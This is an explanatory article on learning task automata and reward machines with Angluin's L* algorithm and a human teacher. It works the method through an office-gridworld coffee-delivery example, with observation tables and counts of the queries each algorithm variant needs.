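# Learning task automata by questioning a person: Angluin's L* algorithm with a human teacher

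## Tasks that depend on history, and the idea of a teacher

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a finite automaton, a simple machine that sorts sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It questions a "teacher" who already knows which sequences are acceptable and builds the automaton from the answers. In most applications the teacher is software or hardware whose behaviour engineers want to model, but it can also be a person who has a task in mind for a robot or another artificial agent. The automaton then describes the task precisely, and the agent can use it to work out when it has earned a reward. People differ from machines as teachers because they can usually tell a good sequence from a bad one but few of them can check an automaton.

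### Rewards that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's latest state and action. Many ordinary tasks break that assumption, and their rewards are called "non-Markovian". Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. If the robot's state covers only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery earns a reward on one occasion and nothing on another. Depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making coffee, the robot may end up making it always or never, regardless of requests.

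Adding memory to the state solves this problem. In the coffee task, one extra variable, "requested and not yet served", is enough to make the reward depend only on the current state, and outside pathological cases some such addition always exists. The hard part is knowing which facts about the past the agent should keep. A finite automaton can represent those facts, with one state for each situation that matters.

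### The coffee task

A common test bed for such tasks is the office gridworld, the running example in *Reward Machines* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020). An agent moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee in certain cells, delivers it on reaching the office, and breaks a decoration if it steps on one. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) traces one successful run, in which the agent steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back, goes down twice into the office and collects a reward of 1. If it had gone straight down from its starting cell, it would have reached the same office cell two moves sooner but earned nothing, so the agent's position alone does not determine the reward.

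Three events are enough to describe the task: c (collect coffee), o (reach the office) and x (step on a decoration). The set of possible events is the alphabet, and a trace is a finite sequence of events, which the theory treats as a word. A labelling function translates the raw situation, here a grid position, into events, and the trace can omit steps where nothing relevant happens. A trace is good if it contains c, then o at some later point, and no x. So "c o" is good, and so is "o c o", since visiting the office early does no harm. "o c", "c x o" and "c o x" are bad, the last because stepping on a decoration is forbidden even after the delivery. The target language is the set of good traces.

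A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of which is the start, and from every state exactly one arrow for each event. It reads a trace event by event, following the arrows, and accepts the trace if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The automaton for the coffee task has four states:

- In "no coffee yet", the start, c leads to "carrying coffee", o changes nothing and x leads to "broken".
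- In "carrying coffee", o leads to "delivered", another c changes nothing and x leads to "broken".
- In "delivered", the only accepting state, c and o change nothing and x still leads to "broken".
- In "broken", every event leads back to "broken".

The automaton needs at least four states. At the start, "c o" completes the task but a single o does not. After c, a single o completes it, and after x, nothing can. These three situations need separate rejecting states, and "delivered" needs its own state because it accepts.

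A reward machine is a finite-state machine of the same kind whose output is a reward. For the coffee task, it outputs 1 on the arrow from "carrying coffee" to "delivered" and 0 everywhere else. Toro Icarte and colleagues end the episode at the delivery, so in their version the agent cannot break a decoration afterwards. If the agent keeps track of the machine's state as well as its own position, the task is again an ordinary Markov decision process. Because reward machines have finitely many states, they cannot express some rewards, for instance one based on an unbounded count of visits to a place.

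### Recognising a good trace, and writing the rule

Anyone who understands the coffee task can see that "c x o" is bad, because they only have to imagine one run. To write the automaton, the same person would have to account for every possible run by deciding how many states it needs and where its twelve arrows go, including several for cases that hardly anyone thinks about in advance, such as a second cup of coffee.

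Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, design their method for a user in this position. In their example, a service robot must follow every pickup with a delivery and make no other pickup in between. The user knows this rule but cannot write it in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, where it requires nested "always", "next" and "until" operators. The user can still reject a run in which the robot picks up twice before delivering.

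Even people with some training in temporal logic often make mistakes with it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people who had already met linear temporal logic to turn English sentences into formulas. Students on an applied logic course got 47% of the answers wrong, and a later group from the same course did no better. Researchers, most of them in formal methods, got 28% wrong. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". Error rates for translating formulas into English were 15% to 24%. These figures are for formulas, not automata, so they apply only loosely here, but the participants all had some preparation that an ordinary user of a robot would lack.

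### Why labelled examples are not enough

If people can label traces, a program can fit an automaton to a collection of labelled traces. This is called passive learning. The program can always reproduce the labels by building a tree-shaped automaton with a separate path for every example, but that automaton doesn't help predict the labels of new traces. Researchers therefore look for the smallest automaton that fits, because a small automaton has too few states to store each example separately.

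Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, define the problem as deciding whether, given a set of good traces, a set of bad traces and a number k, some DFA with at most k states accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones. E. Mark Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Both worked with machines whose outputs are attached to transitions. Lingg and colleagues found errors in later adaptations of Gold's proof to DFAs with a two-letter alphabet and gave a correct proof.

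A later proof by Zhang shows where the difficulty comes from. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) retells it with a small change. The proof starts from graph colouring, the NP-hard problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. It treats every point and every link as an event, and labels the empty trace good and each single point bad. For each link, it labels the trace "one endpoint, then the link" good and the trace "other endpoint, then the link" bad. If two linked points led to the same state in an automaton that fits these labels, the link event would take both traces to the same verdict, but their labels differ. Linked points must therefore lead to different states, so the states can serve as colours. K colours suffice for the network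 exactly when some automaton with K + 1 states fits the sample, so a fast method for finding the smallest automaton would also be a fast method for graph colouring.

Settling for a nearly smallest automaton does not help in the worst case. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, proved that for a sample of n bits it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for any constant ε above zero. A tree that memorises the sample already comes within a factor of about n. Dumitru and colleagues showed that finding the smallest automaton stays hard even when the sample is orderly, consisting of all the prefixes of one string over two letters, as an observer would get by labelling a single long run after every step.

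Instead of requiring a small automaton, one could accept any program that predicts the labels of new traces. The usual standard is Leslie Valiant's 1984 PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis errs on at most a fraction ε of traces from a stated distribution. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that even this is infeasible for DFAs in general if certain cryptographic problems are hard. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, credits them with the first results of this type, which hold whatever form the hypothesis takes. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), the learning task is harder than breaking the RSA cryptosystem. The proof uses the fact that anyone with a public key can produce as many labelled examples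 as they like by encrypting messages, so a program that could learn from those examples would have learned to decrypt.

All of these are worst-case results. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) points out that Kearns and Valiant relied on specially built "bad" distributions of examples, and that nobody has proved a comparable result for automata chosen at random. The coffee task is also tiny. With four states and three events, there are about 268 million ways to draw the arrows and mark the accepting states, and a computer can try them all. On a task this small, the obstacle to passive learning is an incomplete sample. If the agent never stepped on a decoration, no example includes x, and the learner has to guess every arrow for x.

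Dumitru and colleagues list several algorithms that find the smallest DFA in polynomial time when the sample is "characteristic" of the target, meaning roughly that it contains the traces that tell the target's states apart. A learner that can ask questions can obtain such a sample rather than relying, as a passive learner must, on being given one. Gaon and Brafman give this as the reason for bringing in a teacher.

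### Two questions for a teacher

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines the two questions that L* uses. In a membership query, the learner presents one trace and asks whether it belongs to the target language, for example whether "c x o" is good. In an equivalence query, the learner presents its current hypothesis, an automaton, and asks whether it is exactly right. If it is not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a trace that the hypothesis and the target classify differently. Suppose the learner proposes a three-state automaton that handles coffee and office correctly but ignores decorations. The teacher could return "c x o", which this automaton accepts and the target rejects. The teacher could also return "c o x", since the learner has to work with whichever counterexample it gets.

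Angluin calls a teacher who answers both kinds of query correctly "minimally adequate". With such a teacher, L* finds the smallest correct DFA in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

The counterexamples are essential to that speed. Angluin's argument amounts to treating the target as a combination lock that accepts exactly one sequence of n binary events. A DFA with n + 2 states recognises that sequence, but each membership query answered "no" rules out only one combination, so an unlucky learner needs 2^n − 1 questions, more than a million when n is 20. Adding equivalence queries answered only with yes or no does not lower that number, whereas a counterexample can reveal the combination at once.

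When the teacher is a machine, membership queries are easy to answer. As *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) notes, the learner gets its answers by running the existing system. Equivalence queries are a problem even there, because no finite set of tests can prove a model of unknown size correct, so engineers run many tests instead. Frits Vaandrager's 2017 review, *Model Learning*, excerpted in D'Souza (2020), reports that researchers who modelled the software on bank cards put between 855 and 1,696 queries to each card, for models of only four to eight states. Few human teachers would answer that many questions.

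Angluin considered human teachers in the same 1988 paper. She wrote that it seems reasonable to ask a domain expert to classify cases that the learner generates, but that it may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries. As a practical substitute, she suggested checking the hypothesis against randomly drawn, labelled examples. She also saw a difficulty with membership queries, because a program may be unable to produce a convincing X-ray showing the tumour feature it needs an opinion on. A more general question might then work better. Traces of named events are far easier to make up than X-rays, although a learner can still propose a sequence that could never happen in the agent's world.

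Later evidence supports her doubt about equivalence queries. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether formal specifications would keep an agent safe and win it a game. The average score was 45%. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid. Roy and Huang leave equivalence queries out of their method because, they argue, non-experts cannot be expected to judge whether a specification captures exactly what they mean.

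Because of this asymmetry between the two queries, researchers who work with human teachers keep the membership query but have to find a replacement for the equivalence query. They study how to phrase membership queries, how to cope with wrong answers and how to ask fewer of them.

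## How L* builds an automaton from answers

L* uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem both to select which traces to ask about and to turn the labels into states and arrows. The theorem, from the late 1950s, identifies the states of the smallest automaton from the target language alone.

### When two prefixes share a state

A prefix is the beginning of a trace, and a suffix, or continuation, is whatever follows it. In the coffee task, the prefixes "c" and "c c" are interchangeable because the two complete traces get the same label whatever the agent does next. The automaton can therefore be in the same state after one cup or two. The prefixes "c" and "o" are not interchangeable, because adding "o" to each gives a good trace, "c o", and a bad one, "o o". The continuation "o" separates the two prefixes, so any correct automaton must be in a different state after reading "c" than after reading "o".

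Fisman (2018), in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, surveys the learning algorithms that grew out of this idea. In the theorem, two prefixes u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the trace uw belongs to the target language exactly when vw does. If some DFA recognises the language, the prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest DFA has exactly one state per class. Each state therefore has its own set of good continuations. With λ standing for the empty trace, the coffee task has four such sets:

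- After λ, the good continuations contain c, then o at some later point, and no x.
- After "c", they contain o and no x.
- After "c o", every continuation without x is good.
- After "x", no continuation is good.

Every other prefix, however long, shares one of these four sets.

L* treats two prefixes as equivalent until it finds a continuation that separates them. One such continuation proves that the prefixes need different states, but the learner can never confirm that they share a state by testing continuations, because there are infinitely many. As long as the answers are correct, the hypothesis can have too few states but never too many.

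Fisman describes the target as an infinite table with a row for every prefix and a column for every continuation. Each cell holds 1 if the combined trace is good and 0 if it is bad. For the coffee task, this table has only four different rows, and L* searches for a few columns that are enough to tell them apart.

### The observation table

L* fills in a finite part of this table, called the observation table. It has a row for each prefix in a set S and for each extension of those prefixes by one event, and a column for each suffix in a set E. The prefixes in S are candidates for states, the extensions determine where the arrows go, and the suffixes serve as tests. L* fills each cell by making a membership query on the row's prefix followed by the column's suffix. At the start, S and E contain only λ.

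Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, sets out the two conditions that the table must meet before L* can read an automaton from it:

- The table is closed if the row of every one-event extension equals the row of some prefix in S. Otherwise an arrow would lead to a state that does not exist yet, and L* adds the extension to S.
- The table is consistent if any two prefixes in S with equal rows still have equal rows after each possible event. Otherwise a single state would need two different arrows for the same event. L* takes the event, puts it in front of the suffix where the two extended rows differ, and adds the result to E as a new test.

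Once the table meets both conditions, each distinct row in S becomes a state. The row of λ is the start. From the row of s, the arrow for event a leads to the row of s followed by a, and a state accepts if it has a 1 in column λ. The whole algorithm is short:

```
S := {λ},  E := {λ}
fill the table by membership queries
repeat
    while the table is not closed or not consistent
        if an extension s·a has a row that no prefix in S has
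            add s·a to S
        else if s and t in S have equal rows, but the rows of
                s·a and t·a differ in column e
            add a·e to E
        fill the new cells by membership queries
    build the hypothesis H from the table
    ask an equivalence query about H
    if the teacher returns a counterexample z
        add z and all its prefixes to S
        fill the new cells by membership queries
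until the teacher answers "yes"
return H
```

Angluin proved that a hypothesis built in this way reproduces every label in the table and that no smaller automaton does. Finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard for a passive learner, which has to work from a given collection of labelled traces. Easwaran explains that such a collection leaves some table entries empty, and that deciding whether they can be filled in to produce a closed table is NP-complete. L* avoids this search by asking the teacher for the missing labels, but an entry stays empty if the teacher answers "I don't know".

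### The coffee task from start to finish

L* first asks about λ, "c", "o" and "x". None of these traces completes the task, so the teacher answers "no" four times.

| Prefix | In S? | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | 0 |
| c | no | 0 |
| o | no | 0 |
| x | no | 0 |

All the rows are equal, so the table is closed and consistent. The hypothesis has one state, which rejects everything. This agrees with all four answers, but the teacher returns the counterexample "c o".

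L* adds "c" and "c o" to S and asks about their extensions. With λ as the only column, the table is now closed but not consistent, because λ and "c" both have the row 0, yet adding o gives a bad trace after λ and a good one after "c". L* therefore adds "o" to E as a second column. By the time it has filled that column, it has asked 12 more questions.

| Prefix | In S? | λ | o | State in the hypothesis |
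|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |
| c | yes | 0 | 1 | carrying coffee |
| c o | yes | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| o | no | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |
| x | no | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |
| c c | no | 0 | 1 | carrying coffee |
| c x | no | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |
| c o c | no | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| c o o | no | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| c o x | no | 0 | 0 | no coffee yet |

The second hypothesis has three states and handles coffee and office correctly, but every x leads back to the start. In this hypothesis, stepping on a decoration only resets the task, and the agent can recover by fetching another coffee. The merging rule causes this mistake. Both after "x" and at the start, the task is not complete and one visit to the office does not complete it, so neither column distinguishes a broken decoration from a task that has not begun.

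The teacher returns "x c o", which the hypothesis accepts and the target rejects. L* adds "x", "x c" and "x c o" to S. Now λ and "x" have equal rows, but the rows for "c" and "x c" are 0 1 and 0 0, which differ in column "o". L* therefore puts c in front of "o" and adds "c o" to E.

| Prefix | In S? | λ | o | c o | State in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee yet |
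| c | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | carrying coffee |
| c o | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| x | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c o | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| o | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee yet |
| c c | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | carrying coffee |
| c x | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| c o c | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| c o o | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | delivered |
| c o x | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
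| x o | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x x | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c c | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c x | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c o c | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c o o | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |
| x c o x | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | broken |

The four distinct rows give the correct four-state automaton, and the teacher accepts it. The final table has 57 cells but only 45 distinct traces, because some traces appear in more than one cell ("c o" appears in three). The teacher gave the labels of the two counterexamples without being asked, so L* made 43 membership queries: four before the first hypothesis, 12 before the second and 27 before the third.

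Of those 43 traces, 29 include a broken decoration, and the answer to each is "no". A person would see the pattern after two or three such questions. L* keeps querying because the fact that a broken decoration stays broken is not built into the algorithm.

### Finding the faulty arrow

Most of the last 27 questions concern extensions of "x c" and "x c o", which L* added to S only because they are prefixes of the counterexample. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) describes a way to avoid this. Every counterexample follows at least one wrong arrow in the hypothesis, and their method finds such an arrow directly.

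In this version S contains only one prefix for each state. The learner goes through the counterexample and replaces a longer and longer beginning of it by the prefix that represents the state the hypothesis has reached. If the hypothesis were right, no replacement would change the label. For "x c o" and the three-state hypothesis, the replacements are:

| Beginning | Representative | Resulting trace | Label |
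|---|---|---|---|
| λ | λ | x c o | bad |
| x | λ | c o | good |
| x c | c | c o | good |
| x c o | c o | c o | good |

The label changes when λ replaces "x", so the hypothesis has the wrong arrow for x from the start state. The remaining events, "c o", separate "x" from λ. L* adds only this suffix to E and leaves S unchanged. The row of "x" now differs from every row in S, so the table is no longer closed, and L* adds "x" to S as the fourth state.

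The method works for any counterexample z of length m. Let sᵢ be the representative of the state that the hypothesis reaches after the first i events of z, and let rᵢ be the remaining events. The label of s₀r₀ is the target's label for z, because s₀ is empty and r₀ is all of z. The label of sₘ is the hypothesis's label for z, because the hypothesis gives each state the label of its representative. These two labels differ, so the label of sᵢrᵢ must change between some i and i + 1, and the suffix rᵢ₊₁ separates two prefixes that the hypothesis had merged. The learner can find such a change by repeatedly testing the middle position and keeping the half whose two ends have different labels, so a counterexample of 1,000 events takes about ten questions.

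On the coffee task this search needs no new questions, because L* already has the labels of "o" and "c o". The first counterexample adds the suffix "o" and leads to the same three-state hypothesis as before. The final table lacks six rows that the classical table has: "x c o", "x c c", "x c x", "x c o c", "x c o o" and "x c o x". It holds 31 distinct traces, and the teacher labels 29 of them in answer to a question. The consistency check also becomes unnecessary, because no two prefixes in S ever have equal rows.

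Because of this economy, the Rivest–Schapire version's next hypothesis may still misclassify the counterexample it has just processed, whereas the classical L*'s next hypothesis always classifies it correctly. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, gives an example in which a trace over a and b is good if its number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The teacher returns "b b b", the learner adds a state, and the new hypothesis still rejects "b b b", so the teacher returns it again. A learner with a human teacher should first test each new hypothesis on old counterexamples, which requires no questions.

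Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli proposed another variant, also described by Fisman, that adds all suffixes of the counterexample to E. On the coffee task, the counterexample "c o" adds the columns "o" and "c o", and column "c o" separates "x" from λ. The learner therefore needs one counterexample instead of two to reach the correct automaton, and it asks 30 membership queries, one more than with Rivest and Schapire's method.

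### How many questions L* needs

The bounds depend on the number n of states in the smallest correct automaton, the number k of events in the alphabet, and the length m of the longest counterexample. Different rows belong to different states of the target, so S has at most n distinct rows. Every wrong hypothesis leads to at least one new distinct row. The teacher can therefore reject at most n − 1 hypotheses, and L* asks at most n equivalence queries. In the coffee run, L* asked three equivalence queries to learn an automaton with four states.

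The membership bound is a bound on the size of the table. In Angluin's version S contains at most n prefixes from closing the table and at most m from each of n − 1 counterexamples. Each prefix has k one-event extensions, and E has at most n suffixes. Easwaran multiplies these out to

(k + 1) · (n + m(n − 1)) · n

cells, which is of the order of kmn². In the Rivest–Schapire version S has at most n prefixes in all, and each counterexample costs a binary search. The lecture notes give the bound as

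(k + 1) · n² + n · log₂ m.

For the coffee task, with n = 4, k = 3 and m = 3, the formulas give bounds of 208 and about 70, well above the 43 and 29 questions that the two versions used. The bounds differ much more when counterexamples are long. If m is 1,000 for the same task, the first bound rises to 48,064 and the second to about 104. A perfect teacher could always choose a short counterexample, but when the equivalence query has to be replaced, for instance by watching an agent's own runs, counterexamples can be as long as those runs.

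In practice, E often has far fewer than n suffixes. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata*, a blog post on the Rivest–Schapire version, notes that there can be far fewer tests than states. With yes-or-no labels, t suffixes can distinguish up to 2ᵗ rows.

### Why L* needs both queries

A learner cannot always identify the target automaton with a polynomial number of membership queries alone. Angluin's combination lock, which accepts a single sequence of n binary events, is a counterexample. Of its n + 2 states, n + 1 follow the combination, and every trace that departs from it leads to the remaining state.

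The proof that some target forces many questions uses a teacher who has not yet chosen a combination and keeps a list of all 2ⁿ candidates. The teacher answers "no" to every membership query and strikes the queried trace from the list. These answers are true of every combination still on the list, so while at least two remain, any automaton the learner settles on is wrong for at least one of them. Each question removes at most one candidate, so the learner needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 questions to get down to one. A teacher who had chosen the last remaining combination at the outset would have given the same answers, so the argument also covers honest teachers. Since 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial in n + 2, no learner can manage with polynomially many membership queries.

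Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, used the proof assistant Agda to check that equivalence queries without counterexamples do not solve the learner's problem. If a proposed automaton accepts some sequences of length n, the teacher answers "no" and rules out only one of them. L*'s guarantee therefore does not cover a person who can tell that a hypothesis is wrong but cannot point to a trace where it fails.

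The bound is for the worst case. A small task can be manageable without equivalence queries if the learner knows in advance the maximum number of states in the automaton. Two different automata with at most four states each always give different results on some trace of at most six events. For the coffee task, a learner who knew that four states were enough could ask about all 1,093 of these traces.

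Equivalence queries alone are not enough either. Angluin proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all DFAs from them, even when the teacher answers each wrong hypothesis with a counterexample. Fisman notes that this result assumes a teacher who may return any counterexample. If the teacher always returns the first one in a fixed dictionary order, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The choice of counterexample can therefore help the learner, but few people would search for mistakes in dictionary order.

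The form of the hypothesis also affects how hard an equivalence query is to answer. Angluin describes a "majority vote" strategy in which the learner keeps every candidate that fits the answers so far and proposes the set of traces that more than half of them accept. Any counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates. There are 2²⁸ ways to draw a four-state automaton over three events, the 268 million mentioned earlier, so 28 equivalence queries would be enough for the coffee task, with no membership queries. But the teacher would have to judge the combined vote of millions of automata, which is far harder than answering any query in L*.

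### Repeated and long questions

Repetition is one of two further burdens on a human teacher that a count of distinct queries leaves out. A program that sent every cell of the classical observation table for the coffee task to the teacher would ask 57 questions instead of 43. A machine can easily answer a repeated question, but a person loses patience and may answer differently the second time. L* has no rule for contradictory answers, and a single wrong label can create a state that the task does not have. Learning programs therefore usually store every answer and check the stored answers before asking a question.

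The length of the questions also matters. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) counts the total number of events in all questions as well as the number of questions, because a learner that tests software takes time proportional to the number of events it sends. A person also has to follow a trace to its end before judging it. Long counterexamples are a particular problem because, in the Rivest–Schapire version, a suffix taken from a 1,000-event counterexample may have hundreds of events, and L* then attaches it to every row of the table.

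The TTT algorithm, by Malte Isberner and colleagues, addresses both problems. It builds on a proposal by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani to replace the table with a discrimination tree, whose inner nodes hold suffixes and whose leaves are states. To find the state of a prefix, the learner starts at the root, asks about the prefix followed by the suffix there, and takes the branch that matches the answer. It repeats this at each inner node until it reaches a leaf. In the coffee task, the table tests "c o c" against all three suffixes, but the tree needs only one question. Its root holds λ, so the learner asks about "c o c" itself, and the answer "yes" leads to "delivered", the only accepting state.

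TTT also processes counterexamples with Rivest and Schapire's method, but it first puts the new suffix into the tree as a temporary test (*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, 2016). It can later replace a long temporary test with a shorter one. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) explains that much of an overlong counterexample repeats what the learner already knew, so TTT keeps only the new part. According to Fisman, TTT outperforms the other variants of L* in practice, although its worst-case bound is the same as the simpler discrimination tree's.

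Vaandrager and colleagues introduced L#, which stores all answers in a single tree of traces, its main data structure, instead of a table or discrimination tree. Two prefixes are "apart" when the stored answers contain a continuation that separates them. L# keeps a set of prefixes that are all apart from one another as its confirmed states, and compares each one-event extension of these prefixes with the set. If an extension is apart from all of them, it becomes a new state. If it could still match two of them, L# asks about the extension followed by the continuation that separates those two. Any answer rules out at least one of the two. When every extension has exactly one possible match, L# proposes a hypothesis.

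L# learns Mealy machines, whose outputs are attached to the arrows as in a reward machine. Its worst-case bound has the same order as Rivest and Schapire's, kn² + n log m, and in experiments it was competitive with the highly optimised algorithms in the LearnLib library. The original algorithm receives the output of every step in a trace. Wissmann proved that the bound keeps the same order when the teacher gives only the last output, so a person can comment on only the last step without losing this guarantee.

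On the coffee task, the ways of processing counterexamples compare as follows when the learner stores all answers:

| Use of a counterexample | Counterexamples | Membership queries | Events in those queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prefix becomes a row | 2 | 43 | 151 |
| One suffix becomes a column | 2 | 29 | 86 |
| Every suffix becomes a column | 1 | 30 | 89 |
| One suffix becomes a test in a discrimination tree | 2 | 24 | 64 |

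The discrimination tree would be the best choice if only the number of labels mattered. Adding every suffix may work better for a person who can label a short trace in seconds but struggles to find a counterexample, because it requires one fewer counterexample, though six more labels. That advantage shrinks as counterexamples get longer, because each suffix adds a column to the table.

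## What the person is asked when the target is a temporal task or a reward machine

In the coffee example so far, the teacher labeled each trace good or bad, and L* built a DFA from the labels. A reward machine outputs a number after every event, so a learner that targets one directly has to ask the person for those numbers. On the coffee task, asking for numbers instead of labels hardly changes how many questions the person answers.

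### The formal definition

A reward machine reads propositions, statements such as "the agent is at the office" that are true or false at each step. For a set P of propositions, Toro Icarte and colleagues define a "simple" reward machine by five components:

- U is a finite set of states.
- u₀ is the state in U where the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- δ takes a state and the set of propositions that are currently true, and gives the next state.
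- r takes the same two inputs and gives a number, the reward.

In their general version, r gives a whole reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on the agent's exact position and action. A learner of the L* type needs a finite set of possible outputs and therefore works with the simple version. For the coffee task, the machine has two ordinary states and one terminal state:

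| State | c | o | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee yet | carrying coffee, reward 0 | no coffee yet, reward 0 | end, reward 0 |
| carrying coffee | carrying coffee, reward 0 | end, reward 1 | end, reward 0 |

The DFA needs separate states for a delivery and a broken decoration, but the reward machine can merge them because neither leads to further reward. With the states merged, the machine cannot take the reward back if the agent delivers the coffee and then breaks a decoration. Taking it back would require a fourth state and a reward of −1 for the late accident.

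*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) relates reward machines to two older models. A reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are rewards. A DFA is a Moore machine with only two outputs, "accept" and "reject", which are attached to states instead of transitions. Moore and Mealy machines are equally expressive.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, proved that such a machine can represent any reward function on the agent's event history if episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many reward values. It can then even count visits, because the episode length limits the count. The machine in their proof has a separate state for every step of every possible run, so it may be far too large to learn by questioning a person.

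### Asking for a sequence of rewards

In an output query, the learner presents a trace and the teacher returns one output per event. For the coffee task, the learner might present "o c c o", in which the agent visits the office, collects coffee twice and returns to the office. The correct answer is "0, 0, 0, 1", whereas a membership query about the same trace needs only the answer "good".

L* requires two changes. First, each cell of the observation table holds the output after the last event of its trace, as *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) describes. Second, the table starts with one column for each event in the alphabet instead of a column for the empty suffix, because a Mealy machine outputs nothing before it has read an event. *DroidStar* (2017), which applies L* to Android software, starts with the same columns. Closedness and consistency work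 as before.

On the coffee task, the learner first asks about the nine traces of two events. The row for "c" differs from the row for the empty trace, because an office visit after "c" earns a reward of 1, so "c" becomes a second state without a counterexample. The learner then asks about the nine three-event traces that begin with "c". Its first hypothesis rewards every delivery, including a second one and one that follows a broken decoration. Given the counterexample "x c o", with rewards 0, 0, 0, the learner finds the missing third state after 12 more questions.

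The total is 30 questions, against 29 for the DFA with the same treatment of counterexamples. The theory does not promise a saving either, since Wissmann's bound for L# is the same with all the outputs or only the last. In full, it is

(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1.

For the three-state coffee machine and counterexamples of three events, this comes to 57 queries in both cases.

One can also keep the original L* and put the rewards into the alphabet. Xu and colleagues turn a reward machine into a DFA that reads pairs of an event and a reward, and accepts a sequence exactly when all its rewards are right. The DFA needs one extra state, which it enters after the first wrong reward. The teacher then answers yes-or-no questions such as "Would collecting coffee and reaching the office earn 0 and then 1?" This method makes the alphabet larger, with six pairs instead of three events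 even in the coffee task.

### A label, a moment or a number

A person who has watched a run could also say when the task was completed or ruined. Parac and colleagues similarly sort an agent's runs into "goal", "dead-end" and "incomplete" traces. If completion and ruin are both final, marking a trace as completed or ruined also labels every longer trace that begins with it. Once a person has marked "x" as ruined, the learner need not ask about "x c", "x o" or any other trace that begins with a broken decoration.

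The following counts are for a learner that stores all answers and adds one suffix per counterexample:

| What the person supplies | States to learn | Counterexamples | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, for the whole trace | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| The moment of completion or ruin, if any | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A reward for every event | 3 | 1 | 30 |

With marks, the learner asks about the empty trace, "c", "o" and "x", receives "c o" as a counterexample, and then asks only about "o o", "c c o" and "c x". Some of the saving comes from ending the task at the delivery, so the person doesn't have to judge what happens afterwards. The rest comes from the mark "ruined", which means that every possible continuation fails. This is easy to judge when a vase is broken, but harder when the agent might still recover. If the person marks a trace "ruined" by mistake, the learner asks no more questions about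 its continuations.

Stating numerical rewards is the most demanding part of the person's job. In the 30 output queries above, the teacher has to state 87 rewards, of which 79 are zero. Graded rewards are also difficult to keep consistent. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) describes a treasure hunt in which obtaining a map, hiring a guide, collecting the treasure and selling it earn 10, 70, 95 and 180. The agent gets these values from its environment, but a person would have to invent them and then repeat them exactly, because L* treats 95 and 90 as different outputs. If someone gives 95 for the treasure on one trace and 90 on another that should lead to the same state, the learner creates an extra state to account for the difference.

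Hsiung and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were better at comparing two behaviours than at giving specific values. They also mention ordered classes such as "safe", "risky", "dangerous" and "fatal" as possible outputs. A person can more easily answer consistently with a few named classes than with numbers, and L* can use the classes directly as outputs of a Moore machine.

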